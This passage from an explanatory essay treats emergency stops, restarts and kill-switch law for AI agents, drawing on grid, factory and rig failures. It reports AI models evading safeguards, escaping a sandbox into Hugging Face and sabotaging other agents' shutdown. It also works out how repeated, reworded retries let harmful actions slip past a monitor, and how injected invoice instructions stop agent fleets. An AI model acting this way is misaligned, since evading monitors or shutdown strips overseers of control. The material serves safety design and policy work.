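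An overload can also outlast its cause, because refusing a request uses server capacity too. Suppose a refusal takes 30% as much capacity as an answer, and new requests drop to 9,000 a second, which is below the server's limit. If every request fails and users' software tries each one four times, the server receives 36,000 attempts a second. Refusing them all would take as much capacity as answering 10,800 requests a second, which exceeds its limit, so it answers none. New requests would have to fall below about 8,300 a second before the server could answer any. A server with the same demand but no backlog of retries would run normally.

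Crashes can keep a service from recovering in the same way. Google describes a service that ran well at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000. Reducing demand to 9,000 would almost certainly not stop the crashes, because most of the servers would be down and the first to restart would receive the whole load. If only a tenth of them were working, demand would have to fall to about 1,000 before the service could recover.

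Requests that are waiting for an answer can do similar damage. In another example from Google, a service can hold 1,000 requests at once. It receives 1,000 a second and finishes each in a tenth of a second, so only 100 places are occupied. Then 5% of requests stop getting answers, and each holds its place for 100 seconds before giving up, so these requests alone would need 5,000 places. The service can then handle only about a fifth of all requests, and most of the requests that fail had nothing wrong with them. A pause that leaves other programs waiting for an answer could have the same effect, so the software should notify them immediately that the answer will not come soon.

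Some software has a circuit breaker that stops sending requests to a service when too many fail, for example more than 10%. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* warns that this can lengthen the recovery, because the service may still be able to handle some of the withheld requests. The sudden change from all traffic to none also makes the system hard to test.

### The same test for AI agents

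Some of these effects have already appeared in AI systems. During San Francisco's blackout, stopped robotaxis blocked others. OpenAI's long-running model tried again in a more devious way after a scanner blocked it. OpenAI also warns developers against automatically retrying a blocked task. The claims below about groups of agents are inferences from power lines and servers.

Suppose ten agents share a queue of suppliers' invoices and together work at 92% of their capacity. If a monitor stops one, the other nine have 102% of the work they can handle. On a power grid, relays can disconnect overloaded lines, but nothing disconnects these agents for being slightly overloaded. The backlog grows slowly, and a clerk has hours to notice it. Reassigning work is therefore less dangerous here than shifting load on a grid, unless the tasks have short deadlines.

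The cause of the stop may be a greater danger to the other agents than the extra work. Google engineers call a request a "query of death" if its contents crash any server that handles it. An invoice containing hidden instructions could have a similar effect. It triggers an alarm, the monitor stops the first agent, and the scheduling software gives the unfinished invoice to the second. If each agent reads the invoice and stops within five minutes, all ten will be idle within 50 minutes. Spare capacity would not help, because an eleventh agent would stop too.

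Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get past the monitor. Suppose that the agent tries an action four times, its harness restarts the agent four times, and the scheduler gives the task to four agents in turn. With the monitor of the invented example, which misses 11% of harmful actions, the chances are:

| Layers that make four attempts | Attempts in total | Chance that at least one gets through |
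|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11% |
| One | 4 | 37% |
| Two | 16 | 85% |
| Three | 64 | 99.9% |

These figures assume that the monitor judges each attempt independently. It will usually treat identical commands the same way, so the real chances are lower when the agent repeats a command unchanged and closer to the table's figures when it rewords the action each time. If the monitor keeps blocking a harmless action by mistake, then by the same arithmetic, reviewers can receive 64 alarms about one task.

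Stopping a model can also overload its competitors. In ITPro, Guccione advises companies to list the AI models they use and the work that depends on them, while Barlet recommends not depending on a single provider. Having an alternative is sensible for one company, but it may fail if everyone has the same one. Suppose that four providers of equal size run at 80% of capacity. If one stops and all its customers switch, the other three would have to run at 107% of capacity. If the stopped provider had 40% of the market, the others could absorb its customers only if they had been running at 60% of capacity or less.

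Nobody appears to have published the spare capacity of the main AI providers, so outsiders cannot say how close the market is to the point where one provider's stop would overload the others. Customers whose software switches models automatically would all move within seconds, and their retries would add to the load. The switch could also undo the stop, because the new provider would have no record of the block.

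If customers can't stop their own agents, their provider may have to stop more customers than necessary. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals worked for organisations without a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in the result. If the figure is even roughly right, many companies would have to rely on their provider to stop an agent, and a provider that does this by withdrawing a model also stops the harmless agents using it.

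### Spare capacity and refusing work

Spare capacity gives a system time but costs money every day. Google advises planning for the loss of two units at the busiest time. If each cluster of servers fails at 5,000 requests a second and demand peaks at 19,000, four clusters can carry the load, so the service should have six. Staff should test to find the breaking point, since a calculated limit may be wrong. The two spare clusters don't help if they receive the same faulty update as the others.

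When the reserve runs out, refusing some work is usually better than passing all of it on. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends dropping part of the load during a cascading failure. The nine remaining agents, whose load is 102% of their capacity, could keep up if the company held back about one invoice in 45. It should choose the invoices with the latest payment dates, and it should decide this before a backlog forms, because it would have to shed much more load later. Refusing work must also take little capacity, or the system will use up what remains on refusals.

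Refusing work also shifts load, from machines to the people who wanted the work done. A household loses power or a supplier waits for payment so that the rest of the system can keep running. This is defensible if those people can wait and everyone would otherwise lose the service. Functions that must continue, such as cooling the wholesaler's cold store, still need another system to take over.

The task that triggered the stop should not go back to the shared queue. A scheduler can set it aside after one serious alarm, or after a second agent has stopped on it, and keep assigning the other tasks as usual. One suspicious invoice then stops at most two agents instead of ten. This works only if the record of the stop stays attached to the task and to any copies or smaller tasks that the first agent made from it.

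### Matching the stop to the paths around it

A stop should block every way the same dangerous work could continue. For the invoice agents, this means blocking the task as well as the agent doing it, and applying the block to any fallback model. With a shared job identifier, a company can apply the block across its own models. Different companies usually don't share such an identifier, so the customer's own software has to record the blocked task and refuse to send it elsewhere.

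A company can close every route without stopping everything if it knows which parts depend on one another. In August 2015, separate trading pauses for individual shares left traders unable to value the funds that owned them. Similarly, if one agent converts currencies and another uses its figures to pay suppliers, stopping only the first may leave the second paying at yesterday's rates. The company should pause those payments too, but an agent that answers questions about opening hours can keep running.

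A stop's threshold matters as much as its scope. If users know that a company halts all its agents after the hundredth alarm in an hour, some may hurry to finish their tasks when the count reaches 90. Their rush could set off more alarms and bring the halt sooner. Nobody has shown this "magnet effect" among AI users. Hiding the threshold would make a halt harder to plan for, but a promise to preserve unfinished work would remove much of the reason to rush.

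### Limits on retries

The simplest limit is to let only one layer retry, while the others pass the error back to the program that made the request. With three layers of software, this cuts the maximum from 64 attempts to four. Google also recommends a retry budget for each server process, such as 60 a minute, after which the process stops retrying failed requests. If a company instead capped retries at a tenth of the number of new requests, a complete failure would increase the load by at most 10%.

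Programs should also wait longer after each failure and vary the wait at random. If a thousand agents lose contact with a model at noon and all retry exactly one minute later, they send a thousand requests at once. If they spread those retries over ten minutes, they send fewer than two a second on average.

The error message should distinguish an overload from a deliberate stop. It is reasonable to retry later after an overload, but software should not retry automatically after a stop for suspected harm, because waiting does not make the action safer. A message such as "temporarily unavailable" could cause every layer to retry, so a deliberate stop needs a separate code that means a person has to decide first.

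## Who may stop and restart the system, and on what conditions

In many factories anyone may press the emergency button, but only a trained person may restart the machine. A worker who sees a hand in the press knows enough to stop it, even if she knows nothing else about the machine. Whoever restarts it has to know that no hand is anywhere in it and that the cause of the stop is gone.

Reserving the restart for a few people also makes stops last longer. Suppose each authorised person answers the phone 80% of the time. If only one person may restart the system, one stop in five has to wait. If any one of three people may restart it, fewer than one stop in a hundred has to wait, but if two of the three must agree, about one in ten does. That delay is reasonable for an agent that may have broken into another company's systems, but hard to justify for one that files invoices.

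### Toyota's andon cord

An *andon* is a signal board that shows where on an assembly line somebody needs help. At Toyota, a worker who finds a missing part pulls a cord, and a light calls the team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches a fixed point at the end of the worker's station. If the leader solves the problem before then, she cancels the call and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise it does. According to Jeffrey Liker's *The Toyota Way* (2004), the leader has 15 to 30 seconds on a line that makes a car every minute.

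The line stops at a fixed point, so a stop doesn't interrupt other workers halfway through a step. Toyota also keeps a few cars between sections of the line, so one section can stop for several minutes before the next runs out of work. A false alarm causes little disruption, so workers can pull the cord even when they are unsure.

For an AI agent, the fixed stopping point could be the last moment before an irreversible step. For example, an agent could keep preparing payments while a reviewer looks at an alarm, and stop only when it is about to send them. A delayed stop doesn't suit an alarm about immediate danger, so factories with andon cords also need emergency stops.

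People who are allowed to stop a machine may not do so. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. An employee then stopped the escalator, but the man died ten days later.

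Somebody has to stand next to an escalator to stop it, but an attacker could send software a stop order over a network from anywhere. Perez therefore wants systems to check who sent an order and whether that person is allowed to give it. A company could let every employee pause a single agent but let only a few people halt the whole fleet, since a false halt of the fleet would disrupt far more work.

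### Resetting is not restarting

An emergency stop is a *latched stop*, which stays in force after the alarm has cleared until someone deliberately resets it. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires a person to reset the device that triggered the stop. The reset must not start the machine, only allow a separate start command to work. Someone therefore has to go to the place where a colleague saw danger, and the separate start command leaves time to get clear before anything moves.

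While an agent is stopped, its tasks and failed requests pile up, and they may all run as soon as someone clears the stop. A company should hold this work until a person gives a separate order to start. It should also record the stop outside the agent's program, because restarting the program could otherwise erase it.

When people work inside a factory machine, each of them hangs a personal padlock on the power switch, and the machine cannot start until every padlock is off. A company could likewise give its security team and the agent's owner separate holds, so that neither could restart the agent while the other was still investigating.

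A stopped system can also start moving without anyone's order. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. Perez recounts that when the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canada then ordered railways to keep unauthorised people out of unattended cabs and to remove the handle that sets a locomotive's direction.

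The firefighters followed their instructions but shut off something that was holding the train in place. A software stop may also depend on something that runs out. If a bank holds a suspicious payment for 24 hours and the review takes two days, the payment goes out while the agent is still stopped. The review screen should therefore show what is holding each pending action and how long the hold will last.

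### Separate thresholds for stopping and resuming

Some stops can safely end without human intervention. A thermostat turns a cooler on at one temperature and off at a lower one, because with a single threshold it would constantly switch the cooler on and off. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds *hysteresis*.

Suppose that the invented company with twenty reviewers pauses all its agents when the review queue reaches 100 tasks. During a long burst, 500 tasks an hour arrive while the agents run, and the reviewers complete 200 an hour. The queue therefore grows by five tasks a minute when the agents run and shrinks by about 3.3 a minute when they don't:

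| Agents pause at | Agents resume at | Length of each pause | Length of each run | Pauses per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks | 99 tasks | 18 seconds | 12 seconds | 120 |
| 100 tasks | 40 tasks | 18 minutes | 12 minutes | 2 |

The agents run 40% of the time in both cases, so they don't get more work done with the gap. The gap prevents 118 interruptions an hour, any of which could leave a payment half made. But tasks that stop partway wait 18 minutes instead of 18 seconds.

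The system must be able to reach the lower threshold. If work resumed only after an hour without a flag, it would never resume automatically, because the company's monitor makes about 167 false stops in an ordinary hour.

Restarting automatically once a measurement falls below a lower threshold (hysteresis) works for a queue or a temperature because the measurement still shows during the pause whether the problem has cleared. An idle agent does nothing suspicious, so its behaviour score would fall below any threshold and the agent would resume with the same fault. A stop for suspected misconduct should therefore be latched, so that it holds until someone resets it.

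### The software circuit breaker

A service that has failed cannot show that it has recovered unless somebody sends it a request. The *circuit breaker* used in software, which the engineer Michael Nygard popularised in a 2007 book, solves this by sending a few. The names of its three states come from electrical circuits, in which current flows when the circuit is closed. With invented settings, it works like this:

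| State | What happens to requests | When the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All requests go through | Five failures in ten seconds open the breaker |
| Open | The breaker refuses all requests at once | After 30 seconds it becomes half-open |
| Half-open | Three trial requests go through | If all three succeed, the breaker closes. If one fails, it opens again |

Running a few trial tasks is a good way to detect whether a broken service has recovered, because a broken service fails most requests and a failed trial does little damage. But an agent that only occasionally does harm will pass most trials. If a fault causes harm once in 1,000 tasks, there is a 98% chance that 20 trial tasks will reveal nothing. The company would need about 3,000 harmless tasks in a row to be 95% sure that the rate was below one in 1,000. Trial tasks should also run on copies of the data or with a person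 approving each action, because a failed trial could itself cause harm.

Replaying the situation that caused the stop is more efficient. OpenAI did this with its long-running model before restoring access. But OpenAI warns that a replayed model may not repeat the misconduct, because its behaviour is partly random and the company can't reconstruct the original surroundings perfectly. A replay without misconduct is therefore weak evidence unless the company runs it many times.

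### The auction that reopens a halted share

A stock exchange doesn't simply switch trading back on after halting a share. It collects orders during the pause without carrying them out, publishes the price they point to, and then makes all the opening trades at one price. It chooses the price at which the most shares change hands, as in this invented case:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
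|---|---|---|---|
| $96 | 900 | 300 | 300 |
| $98 | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| $100 | 200 | 800 | 200 |

After the mass trading halts of August 2015, American exchanges changed their rules for reopening a halted share. If the reopening price would be too far from the last price, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes, accepts a wider range of prices and tries again. Other exchanges must wait until the share's main exchange has reopened it.

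The auction shows what everyone is about to do before anyone does it. A company could restart a fleet of agents in a similar way, by having each agent submit its next action for review before carrying it out. If 40 agents were all about to reorder the same part because stock had run low during the pause, a reviewer could cancel 39 of the orders.

### Returning in stages

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban 20 months later, but each aircraft could fly again only after its airline had made specified corrections. Return depended on showing that the danger had gone. Perez points out that the order neither set a date for the aircraft's return nor made it wait for the accident investigation to finish. A fixed date could have put an unsafe aircraft back in service, and aircraft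 that had already been repaired could have stayed grounded while the regulator waited for a final report.

In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after somebody demonstrated a way round their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, Anthropic restored access in stages after training a classifier to block the demonstrated method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

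Restarting in stages limits the damage if a repair has failed. If an agent still does harm in one task in 1,000 and handles 10,000 tasks a day, restarting it at full load would lead to about ten harmful tasks on the first day. At 1% of that load, the company could expect about one harmful task every ten days. But the failed repair would also take about ten days to detect, so one day without harm at 1% is a poor reason to move to 100%.

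OpenAI restored only limited internal access to its long-running model, after adding the monitor and changing the model's training. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. But OpenAI was judging its own work, and it published the report on 20 July, before it had traced the break-in at Hugging Face to other agents.

### Who may restart OpenAI's systems

OpenAI's rules for restarting depend on where the stop happened:

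| What stopped | Who may restart it | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Some chats in ChatGPT and Codex | The user | The user believes that the agent acted safely and as instructed, and the monitor stays on |
| Conversations in the API, the interface for developers | Nobody | Somebody has to start the task afresh |
| Research workloads halted after July 2026 | OpenAI's staff | The company reviewed them one by one and changed some of them first |

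According to OpenAI, the monitor can pause a chat again after the user lets it continue. This resembles the half-open state of a circuit breaker, except that the agent returns to full work at once. If the monitor is wrong about the task, the user may have to click "continue" several times and could get into the habit of doing so without checking.

The stop in OpenAI's API is latched and has no reset, so a developer loses the conversation even if the alarm was false. The developer may be able to get around the stop by giving the same task to a new conversation, since OpenAI describes a block on continuing the old one.

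Reviewing research workloads one by one made sense because OpenAI's agents had exploited shared infrastructure. Approving them as a group could have released a job that still had access to the same weakness. Individual review takes much longer, but research can usually wait.

Agents may also behave differently if a stop is hard to reverse. Financial Express reports that Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller and two colleagues tested whether 17 AI models would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. The models interfered in 38.3% of the runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs, and did so more often when the shutdown was harder to undo. Instructions not to interfere reduced the sabotage but did not end it. The setting was artificial, and the results support keeping the stop out of agents' reach more than they support making every stop easy to reverse.

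### What European law requires

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

This duty does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

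The company that supplies the system must build the stop, and the organisation that uses the system must assign somebody to oversee it. That organisation must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez notes that no public authority may operate the stop, although authorities can order a company to withdraw a system or disable its use. The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may approve a restart and on what evidence.

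Since January 2018, EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have *kill functionality*, the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. A firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Its compliance staff must always be able to use the function themselves or reach somebody who can. A companion regulation gives exchanges a similar power for when a firm's own system has failed or a regulator has suspended the firm.

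This lets two organisations stop the same activity, so the other may still be able to stop it if the firm fails to. The function cancels only orders that have not yet led to trades. At Knight Capital, it would have helped little unless the firm had also disconnected the router that kept sending new orders.

### What the United States has proposed

The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. On 26 November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January; otherwise, somebody will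 have to reintroduce it.

The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists events that could lead to an order, such as an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order must be proportionate, so the department might first order a company to disable just one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied. Defying an emergency order could cost it $20 million a day.

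The bill's reporting deadline and exclusions would limit its use in an emergency like the one in July. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but OpenAI's agents took little more than a day to get from their isolated environment into Hugging Face. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to outsiders. The July attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover it.

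A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have to decide within five days. The company would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Perez objects that the bill sets no time limit for a stop and no conditions for resuming.

The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but leave companies in charge of it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that its sponsor, Senator John Kennedy, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on 16 September, and that a single objection from Senator Rand Paul blocked the request. The objection did not defeat the bill itself. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro.

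California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most advanced models, though this does not yet oblige any company to build one. Financial Express reports that the order also calls for independent organisations to keep verifying that the mechanisms work. Five days after the signing, Newsom's office named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

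### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez also studied how often people stop AI systems that are doing harm. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each incident independently, and Perez settled their disagreements using rules fixed in advance and his own judgement. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

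Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents, or 80%. In 340 of these, somebody could have stopped the system and did not, so Financial Express goes too far when it writes, describing an earlier version of the paper, that the unstopped incidents had no usable stop. In the other 632, a stop was possible only in principle. Perez concludes that in 506 of those, or four out of five, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or to make somebody else do so. In the remaining 126, somebody would have had to build the technology first.

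The result is the reverse for systems that act by themselves. Of the 35 agents, vehicles and robots that could not be stopped, 30 lacked the technology and only five lacked the authority. Only six of the 30 were software agents, far too few to draw a general conclusion about them. Still, nothing in the study suggests that legal powers alone would have stopped such systems.

The figure of four out of five depends heavily on one rule, which counts deepfakes and other harmful AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps because no law required anyone to remove them. But Perez acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, so one could call many of these gaps technical. Both models cited the rule for 249 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 249 counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%.

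The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been possible in only 60%. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed five classifications. The database may also miss many successful stops, because quietly prevented harms seldom make the news. The finding that nobody stopped 80% of reported harms therefore doesn't measure how often AI stops fail.

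Of the 241 systems that stopped, only 32 were stopped by a technical cut-off in the system itself. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the other 209. This suggests that written powers to stop a system matter, but Perez finds few of them. Of 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, seven contain a binding requirement to stop, and only the EU's, South Korea's and Vietnam's laws provide for stopping a running system. None fully specifies when it may resume.

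### Who should decide

The company that runs a system can usually stop it fastest, but it also earns money by keeping it running. A government has less reason to protect the company's income, but it has to learn of the danger and establish its authority before it can act. The target of an attack doesn't need anyone's permission to block access to its own systems. According to Perez, Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the July attack on it without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

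Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, opposes a government kill switch. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He is probably right about government orders, since the bill allows 15 days for reporting. His objection is weaker against the duty to keep a working stop, because a company could use that stop within seconds without waiting for an order.

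Thierer also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. That depends partly on what is measured under the law. If a rule only requires a stop button, companies could comply with one that nobody has tried, but the independent verification planned in California would at least test whether the button works.

Senator Paul worries about scope and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act's thresholds would exempt a small developer of such software, but if the software relied on a covered model, an order to shut down that model could disable the software too.

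Perez wants to divide the power to stop an agent. Everyone who controls part of its operation, from the model to the computers it runs on, would have to maintain a stop mechanism, and a public agency could order them to use it when serious harm was imminent. Each order would state its reasons, expire after a short time unless the agency showed a fresh need, and name the person who could certify that the conditions for a restart had been met. This would fill the gap in the current bills, but the agency would still need evidence, most of which comes from the company it would be stopping.

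### Who pays for a wrongful stop

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government issued a second order with the same effect, and an appeals court later ruled that doing so did not violate the first judgment. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The oil spill also did great damage, so the moratorium may not have caused all of these losses, but the successful court challenge did little to prevent them.

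The person who orders a stop seldom bears all its consequences. An official has a reason to stop the system too often, because she will be blamed for a disaster she fails to prevent, while the company and its customers bear the losses from a needless halt. The company loses income whenever the system stops but may pay for only part of the damage if the system keeps running, so it has a reason to stop too rarely.

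Compensation for wrongful orders would make the government consider their cost, but fear of a large bill might delay a justified stop. An order that expires quickly limits the loss without exposing the government to that bill. If a needless halt costs $10 million a day, a three-day limit keeps the cost to $30 million unless the agency can justify an extension. An order should be judged by the evidence available when it was issued, since a reasonable decision can still turn out to be wrong.

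Railway passengers can be fined for pulling the emergency alarm without reasonable cause, but a passenger with good reason to suspect danger does not have to be right. A company could protect employees who halt an agent on the same terms, and charge the cost of an honest mistake to the whole company instead of the employee's department.

Customers may have the weakest claim, because a hospital that loses its AI system has to treat patients whether or not the stop was justified. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, for example by sorting patients by urgency without AI. The Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security consider requiring companies to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Either measure would reduce the harm of a wrongful stop more than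 a refund paid months later, but someone has to pay for the backup even in years without a stop.

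## Keeping the stop in working order

A stop that works when engineers install it may not work five years later. People may have switched it off because it interrupted them too often, or it may have broken without anyone noticing because nobody used it. Outsiders can also set off a working stop to halt a service, and an AI agent that keeps learning may adapt to being stopped.

### The silenced alarms on Deepwater Horizon

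On the night of 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 of the 126 people aboard. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes how the crew had set some gas detectors to "inhibited". An inhibited detector still showed gas on the control panel but sounded no alarm. According to Claims Journal (2010), the chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers did not want false alarms to wake the crew at night.

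Accounts differ on what this changed. Williams said the general alarm itself was inhibited, but according to the Coast Guard, the crew always had to sound it by hand. In *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, the trade publication gCaptain defends the practice for places such as the welding shop, where smoke caused false alarms, and points out that the bridge could still see every detection. The rig's owner, Transocean, produced statements from crew members who had heard alarms, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*.

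The silenced alarms probably did not cause the 11 deaths, because all the victims were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pits, not asleep in their cabins. The crew's failure to act on the alarms that did sound may have mattered more. Detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes could raise an alarm on the bridge but not stop the engines. Several gas alarms reached the bridge, but nobody there shut the engines down, and the crew had no training or procedure for deciding when to do so. The U.S. Coast Guard thinks an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms. But the engines also powered the system that held the rig in position over the well, so stopping them all was also risky.

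The crew had also bypassed an automatic stop that would have cut the electrical power if the ventilation safeguards failed and gas could reach a spark. The chief electrician had heard that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the company's whole fleet ran that way. By then the bypass was normal on the rig, and a newcomer had no reason to question it.

### Standing permissions in Claude Code

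Programmers also switch off checks that interrupt them. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Most of these permissions were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about one percentage point a week.

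A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses all the checks. Some of these may have run on isolated machines with nothing valuable to damage, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. For the rest, the protection lost depends on which check the user would otherwise have had. Manual prompts add little if users approve nearly everything anyway, but the auto mode classifier, which bypass mode also skips, catches far more.

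The best remedy is a stop that people have less reason to switch off. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Auto mode ignores the broadest standing permissions but leaves them in the user's settings, so they take effect again when the user switches to another mode. A permission that someone wrote in a hurry can therefore let a dangerous command through months later.

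### Giving each bypass an owner and an end

Process plants cannot forbid bypasses, because technicians have to disconnect a sensor to repair it. A well-run plant issues a temporary permit for each bypass. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, requires a substitute safeguard during a bypass and a limit on how long the bypass may last. The permit should also name an owner and give a reason.

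Suppose that a company is moving its customer records to a new database. An agent has to delete the old copies, and the monitor stops it at every deletion:

| What the permit records | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The database manager |
| Reason | The monitor flags every deletion of an old record during the move |
| Substitute safeguard | A tested backup, and a limit of 500 deletions an hour |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. today, when the check switches itself back on |

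The bypass should cover only deletions in the old database, so that the monitor can still stop the agent from e-mailing the records. The owner should get a warning before the permit expires, or the check may come back on halfway through a step and leave the work in an unsafe state. Somebody other than the person in a hurry should approve the permit.

The substitute has to work in practice. On Deepwater Horizon, the control panel in effect replaced the silenced alarms, because the people watching it could still sound the general alarm. The rig's procedures required them to sound it after two gas detectors had gone off, but they failed to do so.

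A company can also use permits to find where its stops cause trouble. If the owner has renewed the same permit four times, the monitor is probably wrong about that kind of work, and the company should correct the monitor instead of renewing the permit. Deleting the permit without fixing the monitor would encourage people to find an unofficial way around the stop.

### The chance that an unused stop is broken

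A broken stop looks the same as a working one until somebody needs it. In September 2009, an audit of Deepwater Horizon found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. A control panel near the drill floor was showing faults that had disabled the fire and gas detection system, but neither the driller nor his assistant on duty knew. Knight Capital's staff were similarly unaware for seven years after they moved the counter that should have stopped Power Peg and did not retest it.

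Engineers measure this danger by the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a safety device doesn't work when something calls on it. Suppose that a stop breaks at random, that nobody notices until the next test and that each test finds and repairs the fault. Let *λ* be the failure rate and *T* the time between tests. If *λT* is small, the chance that the stop is broken at a time *t* after a test is about *λt*. It rises steadily from zero just after one test to *λT* just before the next, so its average is

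probability of failure on demand ≈ *λT* / 2

A stop that breaks once in ten years on average has a failure rate of 0.1 a year. If the system needs to stop once a year, the time between tests makes this difference:

| Time between tests | Average chance that the stop is broken | Average time between failures to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 20 years |
| 3 months | 1.25% | 80 years |
| 1 month | 0.42% | 240 years |
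| 1 week | 0.1% | about 1,000 years |

Testing monthly instead of yearly cuts the chance that the stop fails when needed to about a twelfth, with the same parts. For long intervals the simple formula overstates the risk. The exact average chance of failure is 1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*)) / (*λT*), which is 37% with ten years between tests. Transocean had gone more than ten years without recertifying Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer, the device on the seabed that should seal the well in an emergency, although the manufacturer called for recertification every three to five years.

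Bypassing the stop for one day a month adds a risk of about 3.3% that it cannot act when needed, which is eight times the risk that remains with monthly tests. A company that tests its stop carefully but doesn't record bypasses is therefore ignoring the larger problem.

Testing can also be too frequent. If each test puts the stop out of action for an hour while the system keeps running, daily tests alone make it unavailable 4.2% of the time. The best interval between tests is √(2*d*/*λ*), where *d* is the length of the test. For this stop, that is about 17 days, which gives a total risk of about 0.5%. A test that lasts only seconds can run much more often.

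Software doesn't wear out like a valve, so a steady failure rate is only an approximation. A software stop usually breaks when somebody changes something around it, for example by renaming a service, letting a key expire or adding an engine that doesn't check for stop orders. The company should therefore test the stop at regular intervals and after every such change.

Ordinary stops also serve as tests. The monitor in the invented example makes about 4,000 false stops a day, so staff would soon notice if it could no longer stop a task. The command that halts the whole fleet isn't tested this way, so a fault in it could go unnoticed for years.

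### What a partial test misses

Suppose that a monthly test covers 90% of the ways a stop can fail, and that the rest show up only in a full rehearsal every five years. With the same failure rate, the faults the monthly test covers contribute about 0.4% to the probability of failure, and the rest contribute 2.5%. Testing monthly for all faults would reduce the total from 2.9% to 0.42%, but testing weekly for the same 90% would reduce it only to about 2.6%.

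Deepwater Horizon's crew held emergency drills at the same time every week and excused the drilling staff. They never practised for a blowout that would force them to abandon the rig. In the emergency, the captain asked another manager for permission to disconnect the rig from the well, not knowing that he had the authority to order it himself. By then a supervisor had tried to disconnect it. The panel seemed to show that the disconnection was working, but the supervisor concluded that the signal had never left the panel.

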